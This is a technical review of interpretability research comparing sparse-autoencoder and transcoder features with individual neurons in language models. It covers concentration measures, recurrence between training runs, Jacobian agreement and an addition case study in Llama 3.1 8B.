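The gap is smaller when features are compared with features and neurons with neurons. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the second model was 0.72. For neurons matched the same way, the median was 0.46. Neurons therefore also recur between models, but less reliably than features.

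Each feature also matches its counterpart better than it matches its proxy. For base64, this is partly because the proxy includes hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. Another feature fires on the first byte of most Hebrew characters, which may explain some of the Hebrew feature's misses. A proxy that is mostly on or off also can't track changes in a feature's strength. The features and their counterparts may therefore have more in common than the simple labels "Arabic" or "base64" capture.

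The effects on output tokens match less well. For the two Arabic features, the correlation between effects across the vocabulary is only 0.23. Both promote Arabic tokens, but they have small and largely unrelated effects on the other tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary. In an extreme case, two features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, have activations that correlate at 0.98, but their effects on output tokens correlate negatively. Both strongly promote the full stop that comes next in citations, and they differ on tokens that were already unlikely.

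To give less weight to such tokens, the team multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the actual next token. Features that matched well by activation usually matched well on this measure too. The low correlation of 0.23 is therefore weak evidence that the two Arabic features do different things.

Two models could also have similar features only because they were trained on the same text. To test how much structure comes from the data, the team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of this SAE's features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file", and the team could not find sensible interpretations for the others. The data alone therefore doesn't seem to account for features like the four above.

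### How far four examples go

The team chose these features because they are easy to check. It would be hard to write a formula for a feature like "text about fantasy games", which is the team's own example. *Scaling Monosemanticity* abandons the proxies for this reason. Many of the features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet are abstract, so it used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activates a feature fits the feature's description.

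Choosing features for their clear boundaries may also have favoured ones that match neurons weakly. Arabic script is rare in the training data, and DNA and Hebrew probably are too. Rare features tend to correlate weakly with neurons, and a layer with 512 neurons is unlikely to dedicate one to text that seldom appears in training. More common features might match neurons more closely, as might features in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the one-layer study "a particularly extreme example" of work on small models.

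None of the neuron checks measures what makes a feature fire. To find out whether neuron 489 drives the Arabic feature, one would need its encoder weight and its activations on Arabic text, or an experiment that switches it off. There is good evidence that neuron 489 is not an Arabic neuron, but it could still be one of the main inputs to the Arabic feature.

The team expected that some features might line up with neurons and wanted to show only that at least some do not, for which four examples are enough. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for a general audience, goes further and says that most of the properties the features represent are invisible in individual neurons. Counting supports part of this claim. The dictionary has 3,636 features, excluding those that never or almost never fire, so if each neuron could match only one feature,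 at least 86% of them would have no neuron of their own. But a feature without its own neuron can still be visible in one. The summary gives HTTP requests as an example of an invisible property, yet they are among the four kinds of text that activate the polysemantic neuron it describes.

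## How many neurons a feature is spread over

The Arabic feature has 27 decoder coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value. A random unit vector over the same 512 neurons would have about 12, so counting sizeable coefficients doesn't show whether a feature is concentrated on a few neurons. Researchers use several other measures of concentration, which can give very different values for the same feature.

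### Measures of concentration

Let d be a feature's decoder vector, scaled to length 1, and let d_n be its coefficient on neuron n. The simplest measure is the top neuron's share of the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values:

|d_top| / Σ_n |d_n|

Neuronpedia's "% of L₁" column appears to show each neuron's share of the L₁ norm. The top neuron's share of the squared norm is d_top², because the squares add up to 1.

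Both shares describe a single neuron. The effective number of neurons uses the whole vector:

N_eff = 1 / Σ_n d_n⁴

If k neurons have equal coefficients and the rest have zero, each of the k squared coefficients is 1/k, the fourth powers add up to 1/k, and N_eff is exactly k. If the coefficients are unequal, the large ones count for more.

Kurtosis measures how much of a list's variation comes from a few extreme values. For N coefficients that average about zero, it is

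kurtosis ≈ N · Σ_n d_n⁴ = N / N_eff

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some authors subtract 3 and report "excess" kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution.

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 0.6 on one neuron, 0.1 on 64 others and zero on the rest. The squares add up to 0.36 + 64 · 0.01 = 1. The absolute values add up to 7, so the top neuron holds 8.6% of the L1 norm but 36% of the squared norm. The fourth powers add up to 0.136, so the effective number of neurons is 1/0.136, or about 7.4. Depending on the measure, we could reasonably say that this feature involves one neuron, about seven, or 65.

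Here is how that vector compares with some others in a layer of 2,048 neurons.

| Decoder vector | Top neuron, share of L1 norm | Top neuron, share of squared norm | Top ten, share of squared norm | Effective number | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on one neuron, small random values elsewhere | 7.8% | 90% | 91% | 1.2 | 1,670 |
| 0.6 on one neuron, 0.1 on 64 others | 8.6% | 36% | 45% | 7.4 | 280 |
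| Ten equal coefficients | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10 | 200 |
| Random direction | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 680 | 3 |

The L1 share puts the first three vectors in the wrong order. The vector in the top row is nearly a copy of one neuron, but the absolute values of its 2,047 tiny coefficients add up to a large total, even though their squares add up to very little. A low percentage in Neuronpedia's column is therefore weak evidence that a feature is spread out.

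All of these measures depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron. Suppose we rescale the top neuron of the 0.6 vector so that its activations are a quarter as large, and adjust the SAE to match. The neuron's coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.15. After we restore the vector to length 1, the effective number has risen from 7.4 to about 64.

### Dense features in a one-layer model

Nanda measured concentration across a whole dictionary in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. For each feature he calculated the top neuron's share of the squared norm and the combined share of the next nine neurons. He then sorted the features into three groups.

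| Group | Cut-off (shares of the squared norm) | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated by one neuron | top neuron above 35%, next nine below 10% | 3.9% |
| About ten neurons | everything else | 4.0% |
| Dense | top ten together below 35% | 92.1% |

The percentages exclude the dictionary's many very rare features, leaving roughly 6,500. Each of the two small groups contains about 260 of these. Even if every feature in the one-neuron group had a different top neuron, those neurons would make up only about an eighth of the layer's 2,048.

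Nanda had expected many more features to be concentrated in a few neurons. Only a small set of neurons fires on any given input, so he thought single neurons and small clusters should make useful dictionary entries. He can also see how a concentrated feature might work. A neuron adds up evidence and fires once the total passes a threshold, and perhaps a handful of neurons can do this together. But he writes that he has no idea how to reason about a feature spread over many neurons.

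The labels are only rough, though. The vector with a coefficient of 0.6 counts as dominated by one neuron because its top neuron holds 36% of its squared length and the next nine hold 9%. Yet 64% of the squared length lies outside the top neuron. If we divide that 64% equally among 50 neurons instead of 64, the next nine hold 11.5% and the feature moves to the "about ten" group, even though it is now more concentrated.

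"Dense" covers an even wider range. The top ten neurons of a random vector would hold just under 5% of its squared norm. A feature whose top ten hold 34% is about seven times as concentrated, yet it still counts as dense. So would a feature with 31% on a single neuron and the rest scattered at random, which would have an effective number of about 10. The 92.1% therefore shows that few features come close to being one neuron or a small group, but it doesn't show that most features use the whole layer.

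Nanda also says he can't rule out that the SAE learns noisy vectors and that the "true" features are much more concentrated. Suppose a true feature is exactly one neuron and the SAE has added a random vector to it. The top ten neurons would hold less than 35% of the squared length only if noise made up about two thirds of it, which seems a lot for a feature that fires often enough to get plenty of training. If the true feature were only moderately concentrated, with half of its squared length in the top ten neurons, noise of about a third would be enough.

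He didn't study whether concentrated features are easier to interpret. Six of the first eight features he looked at, again leaving out the very rare ones, seemed interpretable, and some of the interpretable features he found were fairly dense.

### What kurtosis adds

Nanda's cut-offs do not distinguish among dense features, but kurtosis can separate them from random directions. The kurtosis of a random vector with 2,048 entries is nearly always between 2.7 and 3.3. Suppose a dense feature's top ten neurons each hold 2% of its squared norm, or 20% in total, and the other 80% is spread at random. Its kurtosis is about 10.

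Nanda compared the kurtosis of his features with that of random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. Almost all the features had higher kurtosis, including most of the dense ones. He concludes that the neuron basis is privileged for these features, since a random rotation of the coordinates would have made the coefficients look normally distributed.

The highest values reached about 1,700. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, this means the fourth powers add up to about 0.83. One neuron must then hold between 83% and 91% of the squared norm, so at least one feature is nearly a copy of a single neuron.

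For most features, high kurtosis is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that each feature favours a few neurons of its own or just that the neurons differ in scale. Suppose a tenth of the neurons have activations three times as large as the others', and the decoder coefficients are random apart from scaling in the same way. Every feature would then have a kurtosis of about 8, even though none has a special relationship with any neuron.

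A stricter baseline would shuffle each neuron's coefficients among the features. This would preserve each neuron's scale but break any link between particular features and neurons. If the real features still had higher kurtosis than the shuffled ones, differences in scale could not fully explain their kurtosis.

A commenter on Nanda's post measured an unusually large overlap between decoder vectors and reports that it remains after removing the concentrated features. Dense features are therefore not arranged like random directions, but unequal neuron scales could also cause this overlap.

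### One neuron at the top of 475 features

We can also ask how many features share a neuron. *How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, 2024) examines this in a two-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple synthetic children's stories. The SAE takes the second layer's neurons as input and has 32,768 features.

He first repeated Nanda's analysis and found a very similar scatter of top-neuron and next-nine shares, and a tail of kurtosis values above 3,000. He then separated the features by how often they fire. Only those that fire on more than one token in 1,000 ever had most of their squared length on one neuron or a few.

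Anders then found the neuron with the largest decoder coefficient for each feature and counted how often each neuron came first. Many neurons came first for only a handful of features, but some came first for hundreds. Neuron 703 came first for 475 features, a fairly even mix of rare and common ones.

A neuron can rank first in a feature's decoder vector without accounting for much of it, so ranking first for 475 features doesn't show that neuron 703 has 475 different roles. In a random direction over 2,048 neurons, the top neuron accounts for 0.6% of the squared norm. The neuron's scale may also explain much of the count, which is 1.4% of the dictionary. In a layer of a few thousand neurons with otherwise random decoder vectors, a neuron whose coefficients were typically 1.5 times as large as the others' would rank first for between 1% and 2% of features. Measuring neuron 703's standard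 deviation would be a good first check.

Anders used the ten strongest examples of each feature to label about 150 of the 475 features by hand: about 100 with the largest activations and 50 that pointed most strongly towards neuron 703. He found the strongly activating features fairly easy to label. They included several for "Once upon a time", some for excitement that promote an exclamation mark, and some for verbs ending in "-ing". Neuron 703 accounted for little of the squared length of these features. The features most aligned with the neuron were harder to interpret.

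We would expect the opposite if concentrated features were the clear ones. A possible explanation is that a feature that mostly copies a polysemantic neuron inherits its mixture of meanings, while a feature that combines many neurons can single out one. However, Anders chose one group by activation strength and the other by alignment, so the difference may come from activation strength. The labels are also one person's impressions.

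Such impressions can prove little. For a while, a bug in his code fed the SAE activations from the wrong layer, and the top examples still sometimes seemed interpretable. He wonders whether directions might carry over between layers, but the explanation may also be that people are good at finding a theme in ten snippets of text.

### The best-matching neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) makes a similar comparison in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its SAEs read the residual stream halfway through the model, so their decoder vectors have no coefficients on neurons and the concentration measures don't apply. The researchers instead used token correlation to compare a random subset of features from their smallest SAE, which has about a million features, with every neuron in all the preceding layers.

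For 82% of these features, the correlation with the best-matching neuron was 0.3 or lower. The researchers compared the text that activates a random set of features with the text that activates their best-matching neurons, and found almost no resemblance in meaning. They also found no strong correlation between the features and any single coordinate of the residual stream.

A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the feature's variance, so these features are not copies of single neurons. But the correlation gives little information about how many neurons a feature depends on. If a feature were the sum of k independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each would be 1/√k, so eleven neurons would be enough to bring the highest correlation down to 0.3. Some of the 82% could therefore depend on about a dozen neurons and others on thousands.

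Nor does a low correlation rule out a neuron that is active whenever a rare feature is.

*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a correlation of 0.3 is very high. In a simulation of the search with random activations, the highest correlation among many neurons never exceeded 0.02. The post concludes that the features are far more correlated with neurons than chance would allow, and asks whether any simple random process could produce a correlation of 0.3 without giving large weights to individual neurons.

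Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so he assumed the architecture of GPT-3 and estimated about 240,000 neurons to search. But his assumptions (a residual stream of 12,000 numbers, 48 layers, and four neurons per number in each layer) give 2.3 million. The mistake makes little difference because, with 100,000 tokens of independent noise, the best correlation would typically be about 0.015 for 240,000 neurons and 0.016 for 2.3 million.

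The more serious problem is that independent noise is an unrealistic baseline, because features and neurons respond to the same text. If a feature and a neuron each had a correlation of 0.55 with some third property of the text, and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would be about 0.3.

A neuron can also, by chance, have an extreme activation on one of the few tokens where a very rare feature fires, which raises the correlation between the neuron and the feature. Such coincidences are plausible in a search over millions of neurons, although a larger sample would remove most of them.

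Even so, the objection is partly right. On average, fewer than 300 of the million features are active on a token, so a typical feature fires on less than 0.03% of tokens. For an on/off feature that fires on 0.03%, a correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron is on average about 17 standard deviations more active when the feature is on. Two units that both respond to something as broad as computer code could not be that strongly related for that reason alone. A neuron with this correlation probably responds to something similar to what the feature responds to, even if it also responds to much else.

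A commenter on the post points out that the other 18% of features have a best correlation above 0.3. If the random subset is representative, that is nearly 190,000 features in the smallest SAE. The commenter isn't surprised that such features exist, because some neurons respond to only one kind of text and an SAE should find the same kinds. He still considers the 82% good evidence that neurons are a worse basis than SAE features.

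*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tests whether the neurons are themselves interpretable, which they could be even if they don't match the features. The researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret, because they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 neurons and 100 features and use those explanations to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

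### Rebuilding a feature from a few neurons

These results are all early. Nanda and Anders studied models with one and two layers, and the work on Claude 3 Sonnet measured only the best single neuron. As late as January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and described this as the first empirical demonstration of its kind. Their finding concerns how many neurons a model needs for a task, and that number can be small even if most features are spread over many neurons.

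Newer studies of how features relate to neurons mostly look for features that match a single neuron. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 3.6% to 31.1% of features in the later layers of 13 sets of transcoders closely match one neuron. These percentages don't show whether the remaining features use a few neurons or hundreds.

They did examine two of these other features more closely, 28197 and 29081 in one of their transcoders. The strongest examples for both are all the word "red". When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", several polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active on that word. Neuron 5039 fires on "red" but also on "transparent", neuron 7405 on many colour words, and neuron 10102 on similar-sounding tokens such as "ted" and "teddy".

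To see whether these features combine the neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski used orthogonal matching pursuit to rebuild each decoder vector from neurons' output vectors. This method first picks the neuron whose output vector best matches the target, then repeatedly adds the neuron that best matches what the current fit leaves over, refitting all the weights after each choice. They stopped at four neurons.

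| | Feature 28197 | Feature 29081 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on neuron 5039 ("red", "transparent") | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Weight on neuron 7405 (colours) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weight on neuron 10102 ("red", "ted") | – | 0.21 |
| Weight on neuron 10100 ("rid", "rig", "rip") | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Weight on neuron 4137 (the letter R) | 0.09 | – |
| Cosine similarity, neuron 5039 alone | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Cosine similarity, all four neurons | 0.85 | 0.78 |

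The combination makes sense because neuron 7405 picks out the colour meaning of neuron 5039, and the smaller weights belong to neurons that respond to the spelling or sound of "red". The fit is also much better than chance, since the best four neurons would typically reach a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with a random direction in a layer of this size.

The squared similarities show that the four neurons account for 72% of the squared length of feature 28197 and 61% of that of feature 29081. The rest could come from many more neurons with small weights, or it could be noise. A reconstruction is informative only if it uses few neurons. The layer has 10,240 output vectors in a space of only 2,560 dimensions, so with enough neurons the fit would always become perfect.

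These examples are hand-picked, so they show that some features are combinations of a few neurons but not how common such features are. The features come from a transcoder, which does not take its own layer's neurons as input, so the weights describe what each feature outputs rather than what makes it fire.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether training can make features more concentrated. They started each feature's encoder vector near a neuron's input direction, then added a loss term that pulls the feature's encoder and decoder vectors towards a combination of its four best-matching neurons. After this training, both vectors of 67% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with one neuron. Compared with ordinary training, the fraction of variance that the transcoder failed to explain rose by only 0.018, but replacing the layer with the transcoder also changed the model's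 predictions more.

The concentrated dictionary works nearly as well as an ordinary one, which suggests that much of the spread in an ordinary dictionary is unnecessary, at least for reconstructing the layer's output. This gives some support to Nanda's suspicion that the true features are more concentrated than the learned ones. But an SAE or transcoder can often reconstruct the same activity in several ways, so the concentrated dictionary isn't necessarily closer to what the model uses.

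Nobody seems to have published a count like Nanda's for a recent large model. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they have no way to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons, and many of Nanda's dense features may be such combinations.

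## Features that match a single neuron

Dunefsky and colleagues developed transcoders because interpretable SAE features typically combine very many neurons, which makes a model's computation hard to trace. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which Shabalin co-wrote, found that transcoder features are also easier to interpret than SAE features. In an October 2026 preprint on 13 openly available transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many of the most active features closely resemble single neurons. They call such features "neuron features."

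Attribution graphs map the units that influenced a particular prediction. In a comparison of one graph drawn with transcoder features and another drawn with neurons, many of the features had a matching neuron that fired on the same text, promoted the same next tokens and had similar connections.

### Matching features to neurons

A transcoder feature reads the MLP layer's input with its encoder vector and writes to the layer's output with its decoder vector. A strongly active gated neuron behaves like two units, one for each sign of its activation, so Shabalin and Piotrowski match features to each half separately.

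| Half of the neuron | Compared with the encoder vector | Compared with the decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Positive activations | w_up + w_gate | w_n |
| Negative activations | w_up − w_gate | −w_n |

Here w_n is the neuron's output vector. A feature counts as a neuron feature if its input and output cosine similarities with the same neuron both exceed a cut-off, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

In most of the transcoders, the features form a large group with low similarities and a tight cluster in which both similarities are high. The best cut-off between them varies from 0.6 to 0.9, so choosing one partly requires judgement.

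A cosine of 0.6 between a feature vector and a neuron's direction is far too high to arise by chance, but it is a loose standard for calling the feature a copy of the neuron. At 0.6, only 36% of the vector's squared length lies along that direction, compared with 49% at 0.7 and 81% at 0.9. The 36% is close to the 35% that Nanda required to call a feature dominated by one neuron.

A feature can also pass the encoder half of the test when it captures only part of what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron's up and gate vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and a feature's encoder vector is a copy of the up vector. The encoder vector then has a cosine of 0.71 with both input directions in the table, but the feature would fire even when the neuron's gate is closed.

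### How common they are

The largest transcoders in the study come from Google DeepMind, which describes them in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*. The ones in the table have 262,144 features per layer. A feature activation is one feature firing on one token.

| Model | Share of the dictionary, two thirds of the way through (cut-off 0.6) | Share of feature activations, same layer and cut-off | Share of feature activations, average over the later half of the layers (cut-off 0.7) |
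|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

Neuron features account for so many activations because they fire much more often than other features. In the 4B model, about 30 of the roughly 47 features that fire on a typical token are neuron features. On average, a neuron feature fires roughly 12 times as often as any other kind of feature, even excluding the third of the dictionary that never fired.

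These features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger models, partly because a larger model has more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this explains the rise, but it can't be the whole explanation at the layer in the table. The 27B model has 21,504 neurons there, or 43,008 halves, and 37.1% of the dictionary is about 97,000 features, so many halves must have several features each.

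The last column shows how much the figures depend on the cut-off and the choice of layers. With the stricter cut-off, neuron features produce more than half of the activations in the later layers of 7 of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share is 14%, for Qwen 3 1.7B.

Neuron features usually account for a smaller share of activations in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from near zero in the first layers to over half in the middle of the model. Across the 13 transcoders, the average share in the first half of the layers ranges from 10% to 46%, and in two of them it is higher than the average in the second half. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to copy.

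A feature that fires often isn't necessarily important, so they also counted neuron features in attribution graphs, using up to 200 prompts per model. For all nine transcoders they tested, neuron features made up about 40% or more of the features in the graphs in the last third of the layers, and at most 33% in the first third. For Gemma 3 4B, the late-layer share stayed between 56% and 61% whether they kept the 100 most influential features per token or only the top 10. The neuron features are therefore not just frequent features with little effect.

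Nearly every neuron has a matching feature if the dictionary is large enough. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and compared only decoder vectors with output vectors, using a cut-off of 0.7. The share of the layer's neurons with a match rose from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000, but did not increase further with a million.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the preprint or repeated its measurements yet. The closest thing to an independent check came a year earlier, when Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the decoder vectors of a transcoder for the middle of Gemma 2 2B with the neurons' output vectors. Only 527 of the transcoder's 16,384 features (3.2%) had a cosine above 0.9 with a neuron, while 66% had no neuron above 0.3.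 They used the highest cosine rather than the highest absolute value, so they would miss features that copy the negative half of a neuron. Even so, both studies found that most transcoder features are not copies of neurons.

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the unmatched features but could not tell which was right. The transcoder may have broken neurons down into simpler parts, or it may have produced features that the layer doesn't have.

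### Whether a feature follows its neuron

A feature and a neuron with similar weights should have similar activity. To test how similar the weights have to be, Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 301 feature-neuron pairs from seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. All the pairs had a decoder cosine of at least 0.8, but their encoder cosines ranged from 0.3 to 1.

For each pair, they measured how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature fires, using the AUC. This is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs were below 0.7, and the difference between pairs depended mostly on the encoder cosine. The median is converted from the preprint's Gini coefficient, which equals 2 · AUC − 1.

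| Encoder cosine | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is good evidence for a cut-off of 0.7. The counts with a cut-off of 0.6 may therefore include features that don't follow their neurons, although only 15 pairs were between 0.50 and 0.70.

Neuron features fire less often than the neurons they match. If we count a neuron as firing when it is among the 32 most active in its layer, the typical neuron feature in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fires about a third as often as its neuron (a median ratio of 0.34). The feature might have a higher threshold and fire only on the neuron's strongest activations, or it might fire on only one of the neuron's several meanings.

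The AUC can be close to 1 even when a feature fires on only some of the tokens where the neuron is active. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of tokens and the feature fires on a random third of those. The neuron is no more active on the feature's tokens than on its other active tokens. But it is almost always more active on the feature's tokens than on the remaining 99% of text, so the AUC is about 0.997.

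A better guide is how closely the neuron and the feature rise and fall together. For neuron 1938 and feature 10995 in layer 20, the AUC is 0.9997 and the rank correlation between the neuron's activation and the feature's pre-activation is 0.86. This feature looks like the neuron with a higher threshold. But this pair is one of the better matches, with a higher AUC than nearly 88% of the pairs.

The match is also looser when a feature fires weakly. On tokens where a neuron feature is the strongest feature, its neuron typically ranks about 12th among the layer's 10,240 neurons. When the feature is the 32nd strongest, its neuron typically ranks about 250th, so a list of the most active neurons would probably not include it.

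### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

A transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly without computing it the way the layer does. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studies this problem with the absolute value function, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose x is very often 3. A transcoder could learn the feature ReLU(10x − 29) and multiply it by 3. This gives the correct output of 3 at x = 3, but a small increase in x would raise the output 30 times as fast as it should.

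We can detect such errors by comparing derivatives. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of its derivatives, in which each entry is the change in one output coordinate per unit of a very small change in one input coordinate. For a given token, the Jacobians of the MLP layer and the transcoder are

J_MLP = Σ_n w_n (∇a_n)ᵀ

J_TC = Σ_i d_i e_iᵀ, summed over the active features

Here ∇a_n is the gradient of neuron n's activation, the input direction to which the neuron is most sensitive on that token, and d_i and e_i are the feature's decoder and encoder vectors. Each term is a matrix, the product of a column and a row. Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened each Jacobian into one long vector and measured the cosine similarity between the two.

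In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's own. The neuron features alone reached about the same value, and the remaining features alone only about 0.05. The same pattern appeared in the late layers of the 4B, 12B and 27B models, except the last few layers, where the other features did better for unclear reasons.

The layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, and in a simple case, a feature that combines neurons matches it as well as a feature that copies one. Suppose two neurons are active, with perpendicular output vectors and perpendicular gradients, all of length 1. A feature that copies one of the neurons has a cosine of 0.71 with the Jacobian, and so does a feature that mixes the two equally in both its encoder and its decoder. A feature scores poorly if its encoder and decoder mix different neurons, or if the neurons it combines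 are inactive.

The low score of the other features is therefore evidence against them, but a similarity of 0.3 isn't high either. Even with the best scaling, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only about 9% of the squared size of the layer's Jacobian. In the late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, the same number as there are active features, gives a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

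The test also covers only very small changes to the input. If we switched off an earlier neuron altogether, the transcoder's other features might still help to predict how the layer responds, but Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this.

### Recurrence between training runs

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random seed should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of some feature in the second transcoder. They trained pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with two training pipelines. One pipeline can also train JumpReLU transcoders, which set a feature to zero unless its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 transcoders use JumpReLU. Here are the results with about 262,000 features.

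| Transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, main pipeline | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK, other pipeline | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| JumpReLU, other pipeline | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the main pipeline, 12,600 features both match a single neuron and recur. About 89% of the neuron features recur, compared with about 3% of the others. A dictionary of a million features has only slightly more recurring features, about 22,000. This is close to the layer's 20,480 half-neurons, so there may be little to find beyond the neurons.

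The JumpReLU result is evidence against this, because at least 54,000 of its recurring features, about four fifths of the total, are not neuron features. The abstract says that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer, but that is too strong for JumpReLU transcoders, which produced the preprint's most striking prevalence figures. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain the recurring features that aren't neuron features. These features might combine several neurons in a consistent way or reflect regularities in the text that any transcoder would pick up.

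Firing frequency could also contribute to the gap in the main pipeline. Neuron features fire more often, so they get more training and are more likely to converge to the same result twice. Comparing them with other features that fire equally often would be a fairer test.

The training method also affects the share of activations that neuron features produce. All three transcoders in the table have 13,000 to 14,200 of these features. But for the same layer of the same model, they produce about 20% of activations in the main TopK pipeline and about 47% in the JumpReLU transcoder. The high shares in Google DeepMind's transcoders may therefore reflect how the transcoders were trained as well as the models themselves.

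### Starting from random directions or from neurons

Encoder vectors start out random, and training barely changes some of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the cosine between each feature's initial and final encoder vectors in one of their TopK transcoders. The median was close to zero for neuron features but 0.48 for the others, many of which were above 0.8. Unrelated vectors would have a cosine of about 0.02, so many of the other features still point partly in their random initial direction.

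Some of this difference follows from the definition. A random starting vector is almost perpendicular to any given neuron's input direction. If a feature ends up with a cosine of 0.7 to a neuron, its cosine with the starting vector can be at most 0.71, and at 0.9 the limit is 0.44. The definition doesn't explain why the median for neuron features is close to zero, though.

As with recurrence, the result depends on the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder that started from vectors of the same length, most active features ended up pointing well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Among features that never fired, cosine similarities with the starting vectors were spread evenly from low to high.

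Random directions can do well on standard SAE tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions that keep key components at their random starting values. One version, Soft-Frozen, explained as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs and had similar interpretability scores. Good reconstruction and readable features are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's features match the model's own units.

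If TopK features tend to stay close to their initial directions, starting them at neuron directions should produce more features that match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder vector to the input direction of a randomly chosen half-neuron plus 10% noise, set the decoder vectors to zero, and trained the transcoder as usual. They call this neuron initialisation. The share of features whose encoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

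This increase doesn't mean that 92% of the features are neurons. The paper reports a similar rise for decoder vectors, from 12% to 93%, which is hard to reconcile with another of its results. With a cut-off of 0.6 for both the encoder and decoder vectors, only about 30% of features matched a neuron after neuron initialisation, compared with 8% after a random start. Most of the remaining features had an encoder vector that matched a neuron but a decoder vector that did not.

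The encoder vectors seem to have stayed near the neurons, as others stay near random directions, because training puts little pressure on them to move. In transcoders with 32 active features per token, neuron initialisation raised the unexplained variance only from 19.5% to 20.9%, and replacing the layer with the transcoder changed the model's predictions slightly less than it did without neuron initialisation. This suggests that the training objective barely distinguishes between many possible encoders, but the experiment doesn't show which of them is closest to what the model does.

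A stricter design permanently ties each feature to one neuron. Each half-neuron gets 16 features, which can fire only when that half-neuron is among the most active in the layer. This raised the unexplained variance by 2.6 percentage points compared with a random start, so features that subdivide single neurons can reproduce the layer's output almost as well as features without this constraint.

Training can also miss units that certainly exist. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP layer to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and number of neurons so that a perfect copy was possible. With a cut-off of 0.7, the new layer recovered 72.6% of the original neurons. A layer with half as many neurons recovered 28.2%. If a transcoder has no match for a neuron, it may therefore have failed to learn that neuron, which may still be important.

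### Addition and line breaks

For a few tasks, earlier work had identified the important neurons or features. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's activity into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, sometimes with an extra hundred added.

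The addition was traced to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. These neurons form groups that track the sum with different periods. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24, so it tracks the last digit. A neuron with period 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for transcoder features that write to the same 16-dimensional part of the residual stream as these neurons. In a transcoder with 131,072 features, they found 87. Of these, 63 had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the 28 neurons and also responded to similar pairs of numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed each group's contribution and measured the model's accuracy at addition.

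| What they removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 24 features that match less well | almost unchanged |
| The 63 features that match well | 75.2% |
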